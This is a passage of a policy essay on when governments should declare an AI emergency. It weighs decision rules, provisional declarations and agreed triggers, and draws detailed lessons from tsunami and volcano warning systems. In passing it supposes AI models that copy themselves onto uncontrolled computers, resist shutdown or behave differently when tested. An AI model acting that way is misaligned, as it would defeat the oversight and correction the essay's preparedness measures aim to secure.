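An AI declaration illustrates the difficulty, because one of the emergency measures Truby proposes is switching critical infrastructure to manual control. Suppose a manually run electricity grid might suffer a blackout costing 1,500. The worst result of declaring becomes a loss of 2,010, while the worst result of silence is still 1,000. Maximin and minimax regret now both favour silence. These rules compare only the worst imaginable loss on each side, so the decision goes to whichever side can describe the larger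 one. They would favour silence here even if the AI disaster were certain.

One reply is to list a danger only if its probability is above some minimum. People must still judge probabilities, but they can agree more easily. The three experts' estimates differ by a factor of 200, yet all of them would accept that the chance is above one in 10,000. Setting the minimum is difficult because the people who set it must be able to tell a fantasy from a danger that has not happened yet. The British government leaves out of its National Security Risk Assessment any emerging risk that it judges less likely than one in 100,000 a year or more than two years away. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) object in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that this excludes the very kind of novel, highly uncertain risk that advanced AI poses.

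The other reply is to weigh the harms of declaring against the harms of not declaring, and I have found no version of precaution that avoids doing this. If engineers put the chance of the blackout at 1%, the expected cost of declaring rises by 15 and the threshold rises from 2% to 5%. The Gilboa–Schmeidler rule still favors declaring, because the worst-case expected cost is 125 with a declaration and 200 without one. The plain average of the probabilities, 7.4%, is also still above the threshold.

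Weighing each possible loss by its probability stops being useful when one loss is unlimited. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes the errors governments could make over a proposed treaty to halt development of the most advanced AI. Wrongly refusing to sign could lead to human extinction. Wrongly halting would forgo economic, medical, scientific and military benefits, and a country that halted might fall behind others that did not. Almost any loss from halting looks small next to extinction, however unlikely extinction is. But a country falls behind only if others carry on, so each country loses less by halting jointly than by halting alone. The same should hold for emergency restrictions on AI services.

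### Finding a measure that every expert accepts

Robust decision making, which Lempert and his colleagues developed at RAND, starts with a proposed plan instead of the usual prediction. Analysts test the plan against a very large number of possible futures, find the conditions in which it fails, and revise it. RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* describes this as a repeated exchange between analysts and decision-makers, who may change their objectives along the way.

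For the three experts, the test would vary the costs as well as the probability. If the pessimist is right, declaring an emergency is worthwhile unless it averts less than 5% of the loss. If the sceptic is right, it is worthwhile only if it costs less than half a million dollars. The next step is to look for a cheaper measure. By every expert's estimate, a measure that averts a fifth of the loss, such as ordering cloud companies to search for copies of the model, is worth taking if it costs less than $200,000. The experts can then agree on what to do in the first few hours without agreeing on the probability, though this doesn't settle whether to shut anything down.

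Mengesha and colleagues applied a related method to governments' preparations. They wrote scenarios for four kinds of AI threat, rated how much various government capabilities would help in each one, and compared the rankings under five decision rules, which ranged from favouring capabilities useful in most futures to favouring those needed in the very worst. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries came near the top under every rule except one, which counted only capabilities able to stop the crisis outright and favoured containing the deployed system. If the result holds up, governments could start preparing before they settle their attitude to risk. The evidence is thin, since the team did the ratings itself and covered only 13 of 65 capabilities. Governments would also find it much easier to agree on preparing than on declaring an emergency, because preparing disrupts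 nobody.

### Which decision can be undone

Suppose a government is deciding whether to flood a wild valley for a dam. If it waits and learns that the valley was not worth much, it can still build the dam, but it cannot recover a flooded valley that turns out to be valuable. Arrow and Fisher (1974) showed in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* that keeping both options open therefore has an extra value, which economists call option value. Even a government that is indifferent to risk gains this value, provided that it expects to learn something.

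Declaring an emergency is public and dramatic, but in most respects it is easier to undo than waiting. A body can withdraw a declaration, and companies can switch services back on, although they may not recover lost business and perhaps lost trust. A body that waits can still declare later, but by then a copied model may have spread to more computers, and nobody can recall stolen weights. Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, notes that every loss is irreversible in a sense, because time passes, so calling a loss irreversible proves little by itself. It is more useful to compare how many options each choice would leave open.

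In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), Sunstein himself proposes a narrower kind of precaution. If a harm may be irreversible and regulators do not know how large or likely it is, they should pay for an "option" to prevent it later. A provisional declaration with an expiry date is such an option. Suppose that restrictions cost 1 unit a day for ten days, and that investigators will know within two days whether the danger is real. If the body declares for two days and lets the declaration lapse when there is no danger, a false alarm costs 2 units instead of 10, and the threshold for declaring falls from 2% to about 0.4%.

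The body could also wait those two days without announcing anything and declare only if the danger proves real. If waiting would cut the share of the loss averted from 0.5 to 0.3, the provisional declaration is better whenever p is above about 1%. Both averages, 1.7% and 7.4%, are above that threshold, so the body no longer has to choose between them, and only the sceptic would still object.

Much depends on what investigators learn in those two days. If they find nothing, the body faces the same choice again with a loss of 2 already incurred, and the losses from repeated renewals can add up to those of a full declaration. With an expiry date, restrictions at least end unless somebody argues for keeping them, whereas an open-ended emergency continues until somebody is willing to take the blame for ending it.

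### Agreeing on triggers beforehand

Governments could agree in advance on observable triggers and on what follows from each, so that the declaring body doesn't have to ask for probabilities during a crisis. Tsunami centres work in a similar way when they act on an earthquake's measured size. Several AI developers have voluntarily adopted such "if-then commitments", which name a dangerous capability and the safety measures the developer will take if a model has it. Mengesha and colleagues describe the tests for these capabilities as tripwires rather than forecasts, because they fix who acts and how without anyone having to predict when action will be needed.

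Experts must still argue about the probabilities, but they can do so at a calmer time. For the sceptic to move from 0.1% to the 2% threshold, the evidence must be about twenty times more likely if a disaster is coming than if it is not. A trigger that meets this standard would satisfy all three experts. Even if experts disagree about how common disasters are, they may still agree on which signs meet it. A model running on computers that its developer does not control, and resisting attempts to shut it down, might be one.

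Triggers also have drawbacks. Strong signs tend to come late, so a trigger that convinces the sceptic will sometimes fire after the pessimist would have wanted to act. Somebody also has to confirm that the trigger has fired. Mengesha and colleagues report that developers' published thresholds differ substantially, that there is no reliable way to establish whether a model has crossed one, and that without enforcement, commercial pressure tends to override voluntary restraint. Disputes about where a threshold lies, or whether anyone has crossed it, can also block joint action, as they have in climate negotiations. A developer that knows the exact threshold also has a reason to stay just below it or to test less carefully near it.

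A list of triggers also covers only the dangers its writers thought of. From 2008 to 2020 an influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register, and the plans built around it did not account for people without symptoms spreading COVID-19. A body that could act only on listed triggers could not declare an emergency over an AI danger missing from the list, so it also needs some power to declare on its own judgement. Each use of that power would again raise the question of whose probability to believe.

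## Tsunami warnings: acting on the first signal and correcting later

Tsunami centres have sent international alerts since 1965, usually before anyone has seen a wave. A centre measures the earthquake, issues an alert if its size, depth and position pass preset limits, and corrects the alert as instruments in the sea record how the water is moving. The centres use the earthquake as a proxy because they can measure it quickly and it often comes before a tsunami.

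The method depends on earthquake waves travelling much faster than tsunamis. In the open ocean a tsunami travels at roughly the square root of gravity times the depth of the water, which is √(9.8 × 4,000), or about 200 m a second, at a depth of 4,000 m. The fastest earthquake waves travel through rock at about 8 km a second. A coast 2,000 km away has nearly three hours between the first seismometer reading and the first wave, but a coast beside the fault may have ten minutes or less.

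### The first hour at the Pacific centre

The US National Weather Service runs the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center (PTWC) in Hawaii, which serves the countries around the Pacific. UNESCO/IOC's *User's Guide for the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center Enhanced Products* (2014) gives a typical timeline for the centre's response. Two minutes after a large earthquake, its vibrations reach the nearest of about 500 seismic stations and set off alarms at the centre. Within eight minutes of the earthquake, the analysts have a rough location, depth and magnitude, and at about ten minutes they send the first message.

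They choose which message to send almost mechanically from those figures. If the earthquake was 100 km deep or more, or too far inland to move the seabed much, they report no threat. For shallower earthquakes under the sea, the message depends on the magnitude.

| First estimate of magnitude | First message |
|---|---|
| 6.5 to 7.0 | No threat, though small changes in sea level are possible |
| 7.1 to 7.5 | Possible threat to coasts within 300 km |
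| 7.6 to 7.8 | Possible threat to coasts within 1,000 km |
| 7.9 or more | Possible threat to coasts that a tsunami could reach within three hours |

Analysts may use their own judgement to depart from the table. The limits date from 2014, and training materials from UNESCO/IOC–NOAA ITIC (2025) still referred officials to the guide.

The first message gives no wave heights, because magnitude and depth do not show how the seabed moved. At about minute 25 a slower analysis estimates the direction and amount of slip on the fault. The analysts feed this into a computer model of the ocean, which finishes at about minute 35, and five minutes later they send forecast heights if any coast can expect more than 0.3 m. To get from deep water to the shore, the model uses a formula called Green's law:

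height at coast = height offshore × (depth offshore / depth at coast)^(1/4)

The centre's formula assumes a depth of 1 m at the coast, so a wave 0.3 m high over 1,000 m of water becomes about 1.7 m at the shore. It tends to overestimate wave heights for small islands and underestimate them for harbours where the water sloshes back and forth. An error of only 0.2 in the earthquake's magnitude also doubles or halves the forecast.

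Meanwhile the analysts watch more than 600 sea-level gauges, including DART buoys, which relay readings from pressure sensors on the deep seabed. The nearest gauges usually detect a tsunami within 30 to 60 minutes. The centre revises its forecast to fit the readings and sends a final message when the danger has passed for most places. Local officials decide when people can go home.

Until October 2014 the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center (PTWC) also told each country whether it was under a "watch" or a "warning". It stopped because its labels sometimes contradicted the country's own, and governments are responsible for the safety of their people. It now gives foreign governments forecasts of how high the water may rise, and they decide what to declare. UNESCO/IOC admits that the old alerts were "extremely conservative" and that most places under a warning never had a destructive tsunami. It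 expected the forecasts to reduce over-warning but not end it.

The American centres still set the alert level for US coasts. According to the National Tsunami Warning Center's *Message Definitions*, a "warning" means that flooding waves are possible and suggests full evacuation, an "advisory" tells people to stay away from the shore because of strong currents, and a "watch" means that the centre does not yet know the danger.

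### Japan in 2011: a fast warning and a bad number

Tsunamis can reach Japan within minutes, so the Japan Meteorological Agency (JMA) aims to issue warnings in about three minutes. To save time, it runs its simulations in advance. When an earthquake strikes, a computer finds the closest match in a database of simulated earthquakes and retrieves the predicted wave heights for 66 stretches of coast.

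On 11 March 2011 an earthquake struck off north-eastern Japan at 14:46. By 14:49 the Japan Meteorological Agency had estimated its magnitude at 7.9 and issued a warning. The estimate seemed right because researchers had expected an earthquake of magnitude 7 to 8 in that area. A minute later the agency forecast waves of 6 m in Miyagi prefecture and 3 m in Iwate and Fukushima. The true magnitude was 9.0, which meant the earthquake had released about 45 times as much energy as the estimate implied.

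The Japan Meteorological Agency's *Lessons learned from the tsunami disaster* (2013) explains the error. The quick magnitude estimate uses shaking with a period of up to about five seconds. Above about magnitude 8, the extra energy goes mainly into slower waves, so a giant earthquake and a large one produce much the same estimate. A better method takes about 15 minutes, but it needs broadband seismometers, and the shaking had exceeded the range of most of those in the country.

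The agency corrected its forecast using a GPS buoy 10 km off the city of Kamaishi, which rose sharply at about 15:10. At 15:14 the agency raised the forecast to over 10 m for Miyagi and 6 m for Iwate and Fukushima, and at 15:30 to over 10 m from Iwate down to the coast east of Tokyo. Coastal gauges recorded more than 8 m before the sea damaged them or cut them off, and marks left by the water in the city of Ofunato reached 16 m. A better magnitude estimate, 8.8, came about 50 minutes after the earthquake, by which time the agency no longer needed it for the forecast. Around 20,000 people died or went missing.

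Nobody knows how many of them would have left sooner with a more accurate first forecast. JMA concluded that the low forecasts may have led some people to think the waves would not top the sea walls. During the event it also announced early readings as small as 0.2 m, which may have led people to delay or stop evacuating. JMA presents this second effect as established in its summary, but writes only "may have" in its detailed findings. It raised its forecasts 28 minutes after the earthquake, and people who had lost electricity might not have heard the change.

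### Words instead of numbers

JMA's reform, in force since 7 March 2013, allows for the possibility that people will receive only the first message. If an earthquake may be around magnitude 8 or larger and the agency can't trust its first estimate, it assumes the largest earthquake expected in that area, or a preset maximum. The first warning then describes the expected tsunami height with a word instead of a number.

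| Alert | Highest wave expected | Height announced | Word used when the size is uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major tsunami warning | Over 3 m | 5 m, 10 m or "over 10 m" | Huge |
| Tsunami warning | Over 1 m, up to 3 m | 3 m | High |
| Tsunami advisory | 0.2 m to 1 m | 1 m | None |

The bulletin can add that a tsunami as large as the one in 2011 is expected. About 15 minutes later, when the agency has a better magnitude estimate, it replaces the words with heights in metres. It still announces the top of each height band, so a forecast of 3.5 m goes out as 5 m.

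The reform also limits what the agency reveals about the first waves. During a major warning, it describes a coastal reading of 1 m or less only as "currently observing", because later waves may be higher and a low number could reassure the people who most need to keep moving. Public bodies rarely withhold accurate measurements, and doing so is defensible here only because the agency knows how a tsunami usually develops.

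JMA now checks its first estimate against the size of the area that shook strongly and the strength of the slow waves. One of its new methods, applied to the 2011 records, gives a magnitude of 8.8 within 140 seconds. The agency also installed 80 seismometers that can measure violent shaking without going off the scale.

The PTWC's cruder table is less exposed to this kind of error. If analysts first put a magnitude 8.8 earthquake at 8.0, it still falls in the row for 7.9 or more, so the first message is the same. In 2011 Japan's system used the wrong magnitude to forecast specific tsunami heights, so the public received wrong forecasts.

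### Kamchatka, July 2025

The strongest earthquake since 2011 struck off Russia's Kamchatka Peninsula on 29 July 2025 (the morning of 30 July in Japan). The table's international messages come from *PTWC Response as a PTWS TSP* and its Hawaiian alerts from *PTWC Response as a US TWC*, both by PTWC director Chip McCreery. The Japanese entries come from the log in the Japan Meteorological Agency's *2025 年７月 30 日 ロシア、カムチャツカ半島東方沖の地震* (2025).

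| Time after the earthquake | What happened |
|---|---|
| 10 min | PTWC estimates magnitude 8.0, alerts Russia and Japan, and puts Hawaii under a watch |
| 13 min | Japan issues an advisory |
| 52 min | PTWC raises the magnitude to 8.7 and forecasts heights for the north-west Pacific |
| 1 h 16 min | Japan upgrades to a warning |
| 1 h 18 min | PTWC upgrades Hawaii to a warning |
| 1 h 43 min | PTWC issues a forecast for the whole Pacific |
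| 5 h 45 min | Waves reach Hawaii |
| 9 h 14 min | PTWC lowers Hawaii to an advisory |
| 12 h 21 min | Japan has lowered all its warnings to advisories |
| 19 h 34 min | PTWC cancels Hawaii's advisory |
| 32 h 6 min | Japan lifts its last advisory |

The final magnitude was 8.8. According to the NOAA Center for Tsunami Research, the first estimates understated the earthquake by at least a factor of ten, which is common for large ones. Fourteen years after 2011, the initial magnitude estimate was still the weakest part of the warning process. The first forecast took 52 minutes, longer than the 40 minutes in the guide.

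Wave measurements then led forecasters to raise some alerts and lower others. *Review of Recent Events and RMI Response* (2026), a set of training slides from a workshop in the Marshall Islands, describes how the PTWC raised Hawaii's alert level after fitting a model to a buoy's reading of a wave 0.9 m high in the deep ocean. Three buoys had reported within about an hour, and as more data came in, forecasters saw less danger to populated areas than the earthquake alone had suggested, according to NOAA, the US ocean and weather agency. The National Tsunami Warning Center in Alaska put the coast from southern Alaska to Mexico under a watch after 55 minutes. About an hour later it cancelled the Alaskan part and changed the rest to an advisory. McCreery notes that the forecast that best matched the buoy readings had started from the wrong description of how the fault moved, so a good fit did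 not prove that the analysts had understood the earthquake.

The waves were dangerous near the source. At Severo-Kurilsk, in the Kuril Islands, they reached about 6 m and swamped the port, but nobody there died. The highest gauge readings farther away were 1.74 m in Hawaii, 0.95 m in American Samoa and 0.23 m in Guam. Japan's prime minister told the public that waves of up to 3 m were expected (Prime Minister's Office of Japan, *Press Conference by Prime Minister ISHIBA Shigeru Regarding the Tsunami*, 2025), but the highest recorded in Japan was 1.4 m, at the port of Kuji. That reading justified a warning on JMA's scale. Most of the coast under the warning had waves small enough for an advisory, so the warning was correct in Kuji but a false alarm in many other towns.

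In Japan, 229 municipalities ordered or advised 2.01 million people to leave (Tuoi Tre News, *Tsunami advisory partially lifted in Japan*). Chile ordered 1.4 million people away from its coast, in what its interior ministry called perhaps the largest evacuation in the country's history (see.mv, *Millions return home as tsunami warnings lifted across Pacific*).

Evacuating carried its own risks. By 1 August the Japanese authorities had counted one death and 12 injuries. The woman who died, aged 58, had driven off a cliff in Mie prefecture shortly after suggesting to her family that they move to higher ground, according to The Nation's *Tsunamis observed in Japan after Kamchatka Quake*. Ambulances took 11 people to hospital with heatstroke, some of them from evacuation shelters. Officials later surveyed emergency evacuation sites in tsunami zones and found that about 60% of all sites and about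 80% of outdoor sites had no stockpiles, according to Jiji Press' *60 Pct of Tsunami Evacuation Sites Have No Stockpiles* (2025). Stocking the sites with water and shade would reduce the harm from every later evacuation, including those prompted by false alarms.

### Evacuations that met small waves

Other evacuations, before and after Kamchatka, were also followed by small waves. In May 1986 Hawaii evacuated its coasts after a magnitude 8.0 earthquake in the Aleutian Islands, and the waves did almost no damage. The evacuation cost tens of millions of dollars in lost business. Forecasters had no network of deep-sea buoys at the time, so they could not measure how much energy the waves were carrying across the ocean.

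In February 2010, after a magnitude 8.8 earthquake off Chile, officials evacuated coasts in Hawaii and Japan, but the waves there were about 1 m high. Japan's meteorological agency had warned of waves up to 3 m in the north and apologised for the overestimate. Better instruments had by then reduced the uncertainty, but not enough for officials to tell a minor tsunami from a deadly one.

Agencies can be even less selective about warnings when an earthquake strikes close to land. In December 2025 a magnitude 7.5 earthquake off north-eastern Japan led to evacuation orders for about 90,000 people. Japan's meteorological agency warned of waves of up to 3 m, but those it observed were 20 to 70 cm, according to The Independent's *Why Japan issues 'megaquake' advisories after significant earthquakes* (2025). It lowered the warnings within hours.

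### When the rest of the chain fails

Chile, unlike Hawaii, cancelled its 2010 tsunami warning too early. The navy's oceanographic service issued the warning after the earthquake and withdrew it a little over an hour later, when it had few sea-level readings and large waves were still arriving. The tsunami killed more than 100 people. The standard for cancelling a warning should be at least as strict as the standard for issuing one, because people who have gone home are harder to evacuate again. In 2025 the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center kept Hawaii under a warning for about three and a half hours after the waves began to arrive.

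In December 2004, scientists in Hawaii detected the magnitude 9.1 earthquake off Sumatra within minutes, although they first estimated it at 8.0. No warning system covered the Indian Ocean, and the scientists had no list of officials there to call. The waves took about two hours to reach Sri Lanka and India, which was enough time to clear many beaches. About 230,000 people died. Governments later set up warning systems for the Indian Ocean, the Caribbean, and the north-east Atlantic and Mediterranean.

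In September 2018, a tsunami warning came too late for Palu, on the Indonesian island of Sulawesi. Indonesia's agency issued it about five minutes after a magnitude 7.5 earthquake and ended it about half an hour later, but waves had reached the bay within minutes, and the earthquake had cut power and phone lines. The fault had slipped mostly sideways, which normally moves little water, and underwater landslides probably made the waves larger. The Japan Meteorological Agency accepts that magnitude is a poor guide to waves from landslides and is working on forecasts that start from offshore gauges instead. On a coast as close to the source as Palu's, people have to treat the shaking itself as the warning.

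On 29 November 2026, a magnitude 7.4 earthquake struck off the Aleutians, and the National Weather Service issued a tsunami warning for that area only. Washington State's emergency managers mistakenly responded by sounding the sirens along their own coast. OPB's *Washington Emergency Management takes blame for false tsunami siren* (2026) describes cars crowding a hill in Ilwaco, with reports of gridlock and minor collisions. A spokesperson said that staff had acted "before fully understanding the warning". They had time to read it, because even a tsunami from a magnitude 9.2 earthquake near Kodiak Island, Alaska, would take more than three hours to reach that coast. Acting quickly is worth some mistakes when a tsunami could arrive in ten minutes, but with three hours, staff can first check which areas a warning covers.

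### What the method needs

A trigger like the PTWC's needs a precursor that people can measure in minutes and a tested theory that links the measurement to the harm. It also needs enough time for people to act and a way to check the forecast before the harm arrives. In Palu there was too little time to act, and in Chile officials cancelled the warning without an adequate check. Japan had a check in 2011, but the first measurement was wrong and the correction came after many people had decided what to do. The trigger also needs an earlier agreement about who receives the message and what they do with it, which was missing in 2004.

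AI events meet these conditions only in part. Tests of dangerous abilities and logs of unusual behaviour can serve as precursors, but a developer usually holds them, whereas many countries share seismic data. Test results may also be less reliable than seismic readings, because a model may behave differently when it is being tested. Physics can predict a wave's height at the shore from a movement of the seabed, but no tested theory can predict harm from a test score, so a table like the PTWC's could not reliably show how far the harm would reach. The delay before harm is also unknown, since a thief might misuse stolen weights the same day or never. Confirmation is more promising for some events, because cloud companies can search their computers for copies of a runaway model, but a search that finds nothing doesn't rule out copies on computers that nobody searched.

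## Alert levels for slow dangers: what volcano warnings show

A tsunami centre has minutes to decide whether to alert a coast, but a volcano can rumble and swell for weeks or decades, and often the unrest dies away without an eruption. Most volcano observatories therefore publish an alert level, one step on a short scale from quiet to eruption, and change it as the evidence changes. A similar scale for AI incidents would let officials respond to a worrying sign without immediately having to choose between saying nothing and declaring an emergency.

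### The American and Italian scales

The US Geological Survey (USGS), which runs most of the country's volcano observatories, adopted its current scale in 2006. It chose the four terms to match the National Weather Service's storm and flood warnings, according to Big Island Video News (2022). The table paraphrases the definitions in the USGS (2006) fact sheet.

| Level | State of the volcano |
|---|---|
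| Normal | Quiet, with no eruption |
| Advisory | Unrest above the usual background |
| Watch | Growing unrest and a greater chance of eruption at an unknown time, or an eruption with limited hazards |
| Warning | A hazardous eruption is imminent, under way or suspected |

According to USGS, scientists at each observatory choose the alert level using monitoring data and their knowledge of the volcano, and they publish details of the activity whenever the level changes. The level does not require anyone to leave, and local officials and park managers decide whether to close a road or evacuate a town.

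Scientists can skip levels when they raise a volcano alert. Mauna Loa in Hawaii was at Advisory on 26 November 2022, when Big Island Video News explained the levels. It began to erupt late the next evening, and the observatory raised the alert straight to Warning.

Italy has two linked scales for the volcano Campi Flegrei, and different people control them. The first uses a colour to show the volcano's state. According to its guide *Are you prepared?*, Protezione Civile, the national civil protection department, declares the colour jointly with the regional authorities, after hearing from the Vesuvius Observatory and a national commission of experts. The second scale sets out phases of action, and only the prime minister can declare the two upper phases.

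| Colour | Phase | What the authorities do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Ordinary activity | Monitor as usual |
| Yellow | Attention | Monitor more closely and check the emergency plans |
| Orange | Pre-alarm | Move hospital patients, prisoners, farm animals and important artworks, and pay residents who choose to leave |
| Red | Alarm | Move everyone out of the red zone within 72 hours |

About 500,000 people live in the red zone, which pyroclastic flows could reach, according to Regione Campania's *Campi Flegrei*. Buildings offer no protection from these flows, so the alarm would have to come at least three days before the eruption. Protezione Civile tells residents that scientists cannot predict with certainty when, how or where the next eruption will happen.

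### How often the level rose in time

Winson, Costa and colleagues (2014), in *An analysis of the issuance of volcanic alert levels during volcanic crises*, compared the alert levels at 60 volcanoes in 11 countries with 194 eruptions there between 1990 and 2013. They followed the level for each eruption from 30 days before it began until it ended.

| What scientists did with the level | Share of eruptions |
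|---|---|
| Never raised it | 39% |
| Raised it only after the eruption had begun | 39% |
| Raised it, then lowered it before the eruption | 3% |
| Raised it beforehand, but not high enough | 14% |
| Raised it in steps to a suitably high level | 5% |

Even with the "not high enough" group included, the alert level had been raised before only 19% of eruptions. Most of the eruptions were small, and a burst of steam and old rock may give hardly any warning. Among the 40 larger eruptions, the share was about 30%. Instruments also seem to matter. The share was 14% at volcanoes with one or two seismometers close by and 43% at those with three or four and better gas and ground measurements, although Winson and colleagues knew only the latest state of each network, not its state at the time of the eruption.

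A third of all the alerts were for unrest that ended without an eruption. These are false alarms by the usual definition, but Winson and colleagues count them all as appropriate because the reports showed that the volcanoes were restless. On that basis, 55% of alerts were appropriate. I think their method is right for a level that only describes the volcano, but once officials use the level to evacuate people, residents will reasonably judge it as a forecast. The 55% also leaves out restless volcanoes whose level nobody raised, because there is no record of how many there were.

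Scientists raised the alert level and then lowered it too soon before only five of the 194 eruptions, but they missed or were late for about 150. Winson and colleagues conclude that observatories should raise levels more freely, which the cost-loss rule also supports. They suspect that some observatories hold back for fear of alarming the public or driving away tourists.

Scientists in Alaska later checked their own observatory's record for 53 eruptions between 1989 and 2017 and found similar results. They had warned before 7 of the 21 eruptions at volcanoes with working seismometers, and before 2 of the other 32. But they had warned before all four large eruptions at volcanoes that had been quiet for more than 15 years.

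A low level can also mislead people who take it as a promise of safety. Japan's Ontake volcano was at level 1 of 5, officially labelled "normal", when it erupted in September 2014, even though small earthquakes had become much more frequent about two weeks before. Japan's meteorological agency has since replaced the label with a reminder that the volcano is active. Three weeks before Whakaari erupted in December 2019, scientists raised its level from 1 to 2, the highest on New Zealand's scale for a volcano that is not erupting, but tour companies kept taking visitors to the island.

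### From evidence to evacuation

The 1985 eruption of Nevado del Ruiz in Colombia was the deadliest since Mont Pelée's in 1902. The volcano had been showing signs of unrest for about a year when geologists finished a hazard map that October, which showed that mudflows could reach the town of Armero. Some politicians and business leaders called such warnings alarmist. On the afternoon of 13 November ash began to fall on the town, and soon after nine that evening an eruption melted part of the volcano's ice cap. The mudflows took about two and a half hours to reach Armero, but no effective evacuation order came in that time, and about 23,000 people died in the area. The volcanologist Barry Voight, who studied the disaster, blamed officials who were unwilling to accept the consequences of an early evacuation or a false alarm.

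Nine years earlier, French officials on the Caribbean island of Guadeloupe had accepted that cost. La Soufrière began a series of steam explosions in July 1976, and in August the prefect ordered about 73,000 people to leave. Some stayed away for as long as nine months, but no major eruption came. (Ardid and colleagues place this crisis on Saint Vincent, which has a volcano of the same name, and date the Ruiz disaster to 1975.)

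The evacuation is also remembered for the quarrel among the scientists. Robert Brousse reported fresh volcanic glass in the ash, which would have been a sign that magma was rising, but the glass later turned out not to be fresh. Haroun Tazieff, the best-known French volcanologist of the time, said publicly that there was no danger of a major eruption. Claude Allègre, the head of the institute in Paris where Tazieff worked, supported the evacuation and removed Tazieff from his post.

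Much of the argument confused whether magma was rising with whether the risk justified moving 73,000 people. If the chance of a major eruption was 5%, Tazieff was probably right about the volcano, but the evacuation could still have been the right decision. Researchers later applied a probabilistic model to the 1976 evidence and found that the decision was appropriate, given how uncertain the danger was.

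Winson and colleagues describe how the volcano team at Pinatubo in the Philippines created a five-level scale during the 1991 crisis to communicate more simply with officials. Level 3 meant that an eruption was possible within two weeks, level 4 that one was possible within 24 hours, and level 5 that one had begun. The team declared level 3 on 5 June, level 4 on 7 June and level 5 on 9 June, and the United States evacuated its nearby Clark Air Base on 10 June. The first big explosion came on 12 June and the main eruption on 15 June.

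Several hundred people died, many of them when roofs collapsed under wet ash, but American and Philippine scientists estimate that the forecasts saved at least 5,000 lives. The team was also lucky that the volcano became more active so quickly. If it had gone quiet for a month after level 4, residents would have gone home and the next evacuation order would have been harder to give.

#### The cost of the lowest step

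Alert scales are attractive partly because the first step seems likely to do little harm. In May 1982 the USGS issued a "notice of potential volcanic hazard" for the area around Mammoth Lakes, a ski town in California, after strong earthquakes and swelling of the ground. A notice was the lowest of three levels, below a watch and a warning. The Los Angeles Times reported it before local officials had heard about it, and many readers thought it meant an eruption was expected, but none came. House prices reportedly fell by about 40% over the next few years and many businesses closed, though the earthquakes and a national recession would have hurt the town anyway.

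In 1983 the USGS abolished the two lower grades and kept only the warning. That protected towns from the damage mild statements could do, but left scientists with no formal way to express mild concern. The 2006 scale restored lower levels. A low-level public alert that named an AI company could similarly damage its customers' confidence and its share price. Governments may therefore prefer to keep the first steps confidential, but then people at risk would not hear about them.

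#### Acting before anyone knows the cause

In early February 2025 thousands of earthquakes struck between the Greek island of Santorini and its neighbour Amorgos, the largest of magnitude 5.3. Scientists disagreed at first about whether the volcanoes were involved, and officials in Athens thought ordinary fault movement was the more likely cause. Greece declared a state of emergency on Santorini anyway and closed the schools. More than 11,000 people left, most by choice. Later analyses found that a large volume of magma had moved sideways through the crust and stopped a few kilometres beneath the seabed.

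The authorities could act because their measures made sense whichever explanation was right. People are safer away from cliffs and old buildings in an earthquake, whatever causes it. The first outages of an AI emergency may be just as hard to explain, but authorities need not know the cause before taking measures such as isolating the affected networks.

### Should scientists set levels or only give probabilities?

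Since the Guadeloupe quarrel, volcanologists have disputed whether scientists should set alert levels that lead to evacuations. A scientist who raises the level knowing that an evacuation will follow has in effect ordered it. But scientists have no mandate to decide how much disruption a town should bear, and they may bias their reading of the evidence toward the outcome they prefer.

Paolo Papale, an Italian volcanologist, argues in *Rational volcanic hazard forecasts and the use of volcanic alert levels* that scientists should forecast the hazard as a probability and leave decisions about risk to the authorities. Warner Marzocchi and his colleagues take a similar position and add a way to connect forecasts to decisions. Before a crisis, officials use the cost-loss rule to set the probability at which they will act. During the crisis, scientists estimate the probability, and officials take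 the agreed action if it reaches that threshold. The prosecution of scientists after the 2009 earthquake at L'Aquila gave Italian researchers a personal reason to care about this division of responsibility.

There is good evidence that alert levels mix the state of a volcano with the risk to people. At Sinabung in Indonesia in 2013, ash columns rose 7 to 10 km, but the observatory kept the volcano below the top level because few people were in danger. It raised the level only when the lava dome was likely to collapse, so that the evacuations would match the risk. This was a sensible way to decide on evacuations, but it made the level a poor description of the volcano's activity. American observatories apply the national scale in different ways, and their scientists also weigh social and environmental risks when they choose a level.

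Defenders of alert levels reply that officials and the public can do little with a probability alone. A mayor who hears "4% in the next month" will ask the scientist what to do, and a scientist who refuses to answer is still responsible for what happens next. Defenders add that an agreed level can express a joint judgement when experts' estimates differ widely. Some social scientists who have studied observatories think regular conversation between scientists and the people who use the scale matters more than the scale itself.

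The case for publishing probabilities instead of alert levels is stronger where scientists can defend a number, as they sometimes can at volcanoes that erupt often. Campi Flegrei last erupted in 1538, so any probability there depends heavily on expert judgement, and publishing it to the nearest percent would hide disagreement among the experts. A body can also publish both a level and a probability. Italy's revised scale of 2025 includes a field for the probability of an eruption alongside each level, according to Protezione Civile's *Aggiornamento dei livelli di allerta per lo stato di attività del vulcano* (2025).

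Governments have already separated assessment from action on AI, since their AI safety institutes can test models but cannot order anything. The Ruiz disaster shows the danger of stopping there. Colombia's geologists assessed the threat, but nobody had agreed in advance which official would order an evacuation or on what signal.

### Lowering a level, and unrest that lasts for years

Lowering a level is risky because volcanoes sometimes go quiet just before they erupt. At Pinatubo, the team therefore had to hold level 4 for a week and level 3 for 72 hours after activity declined before going down a step. Under USGS definitions, an Advisory can also mean that activity has fallen substantially but scientists are still watching for it to resume, so an observatory can come down from a Warning without announcing that the danger is over.

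Long alerts wear people out even when scientists are right to keep them. Colombia put Nevado del Ruiz on orange alert for about three months in 2023 and asked around 2,500 families near the crater to move. Many stayed, and no major eruption followed. La Soufrière of Guadeloupe has been on yellow alert since 1999.

The Campi Flegrei volcano has been at yellow alert since 2012. The ground there has been rising since about 2006, as it did in 1982–84, when Italy moved some 40,000 people out of the town of Pozzuoli and no eruption followed. In March 2025 the head of civil protection, Fabio Ciciliano, admitted that the four alert colours might be too coarse. He told the broadcaster Rainews that the effects of the unrest had grown since 2012 but that the volcano was still far from orange (la Repubblica, 2025).

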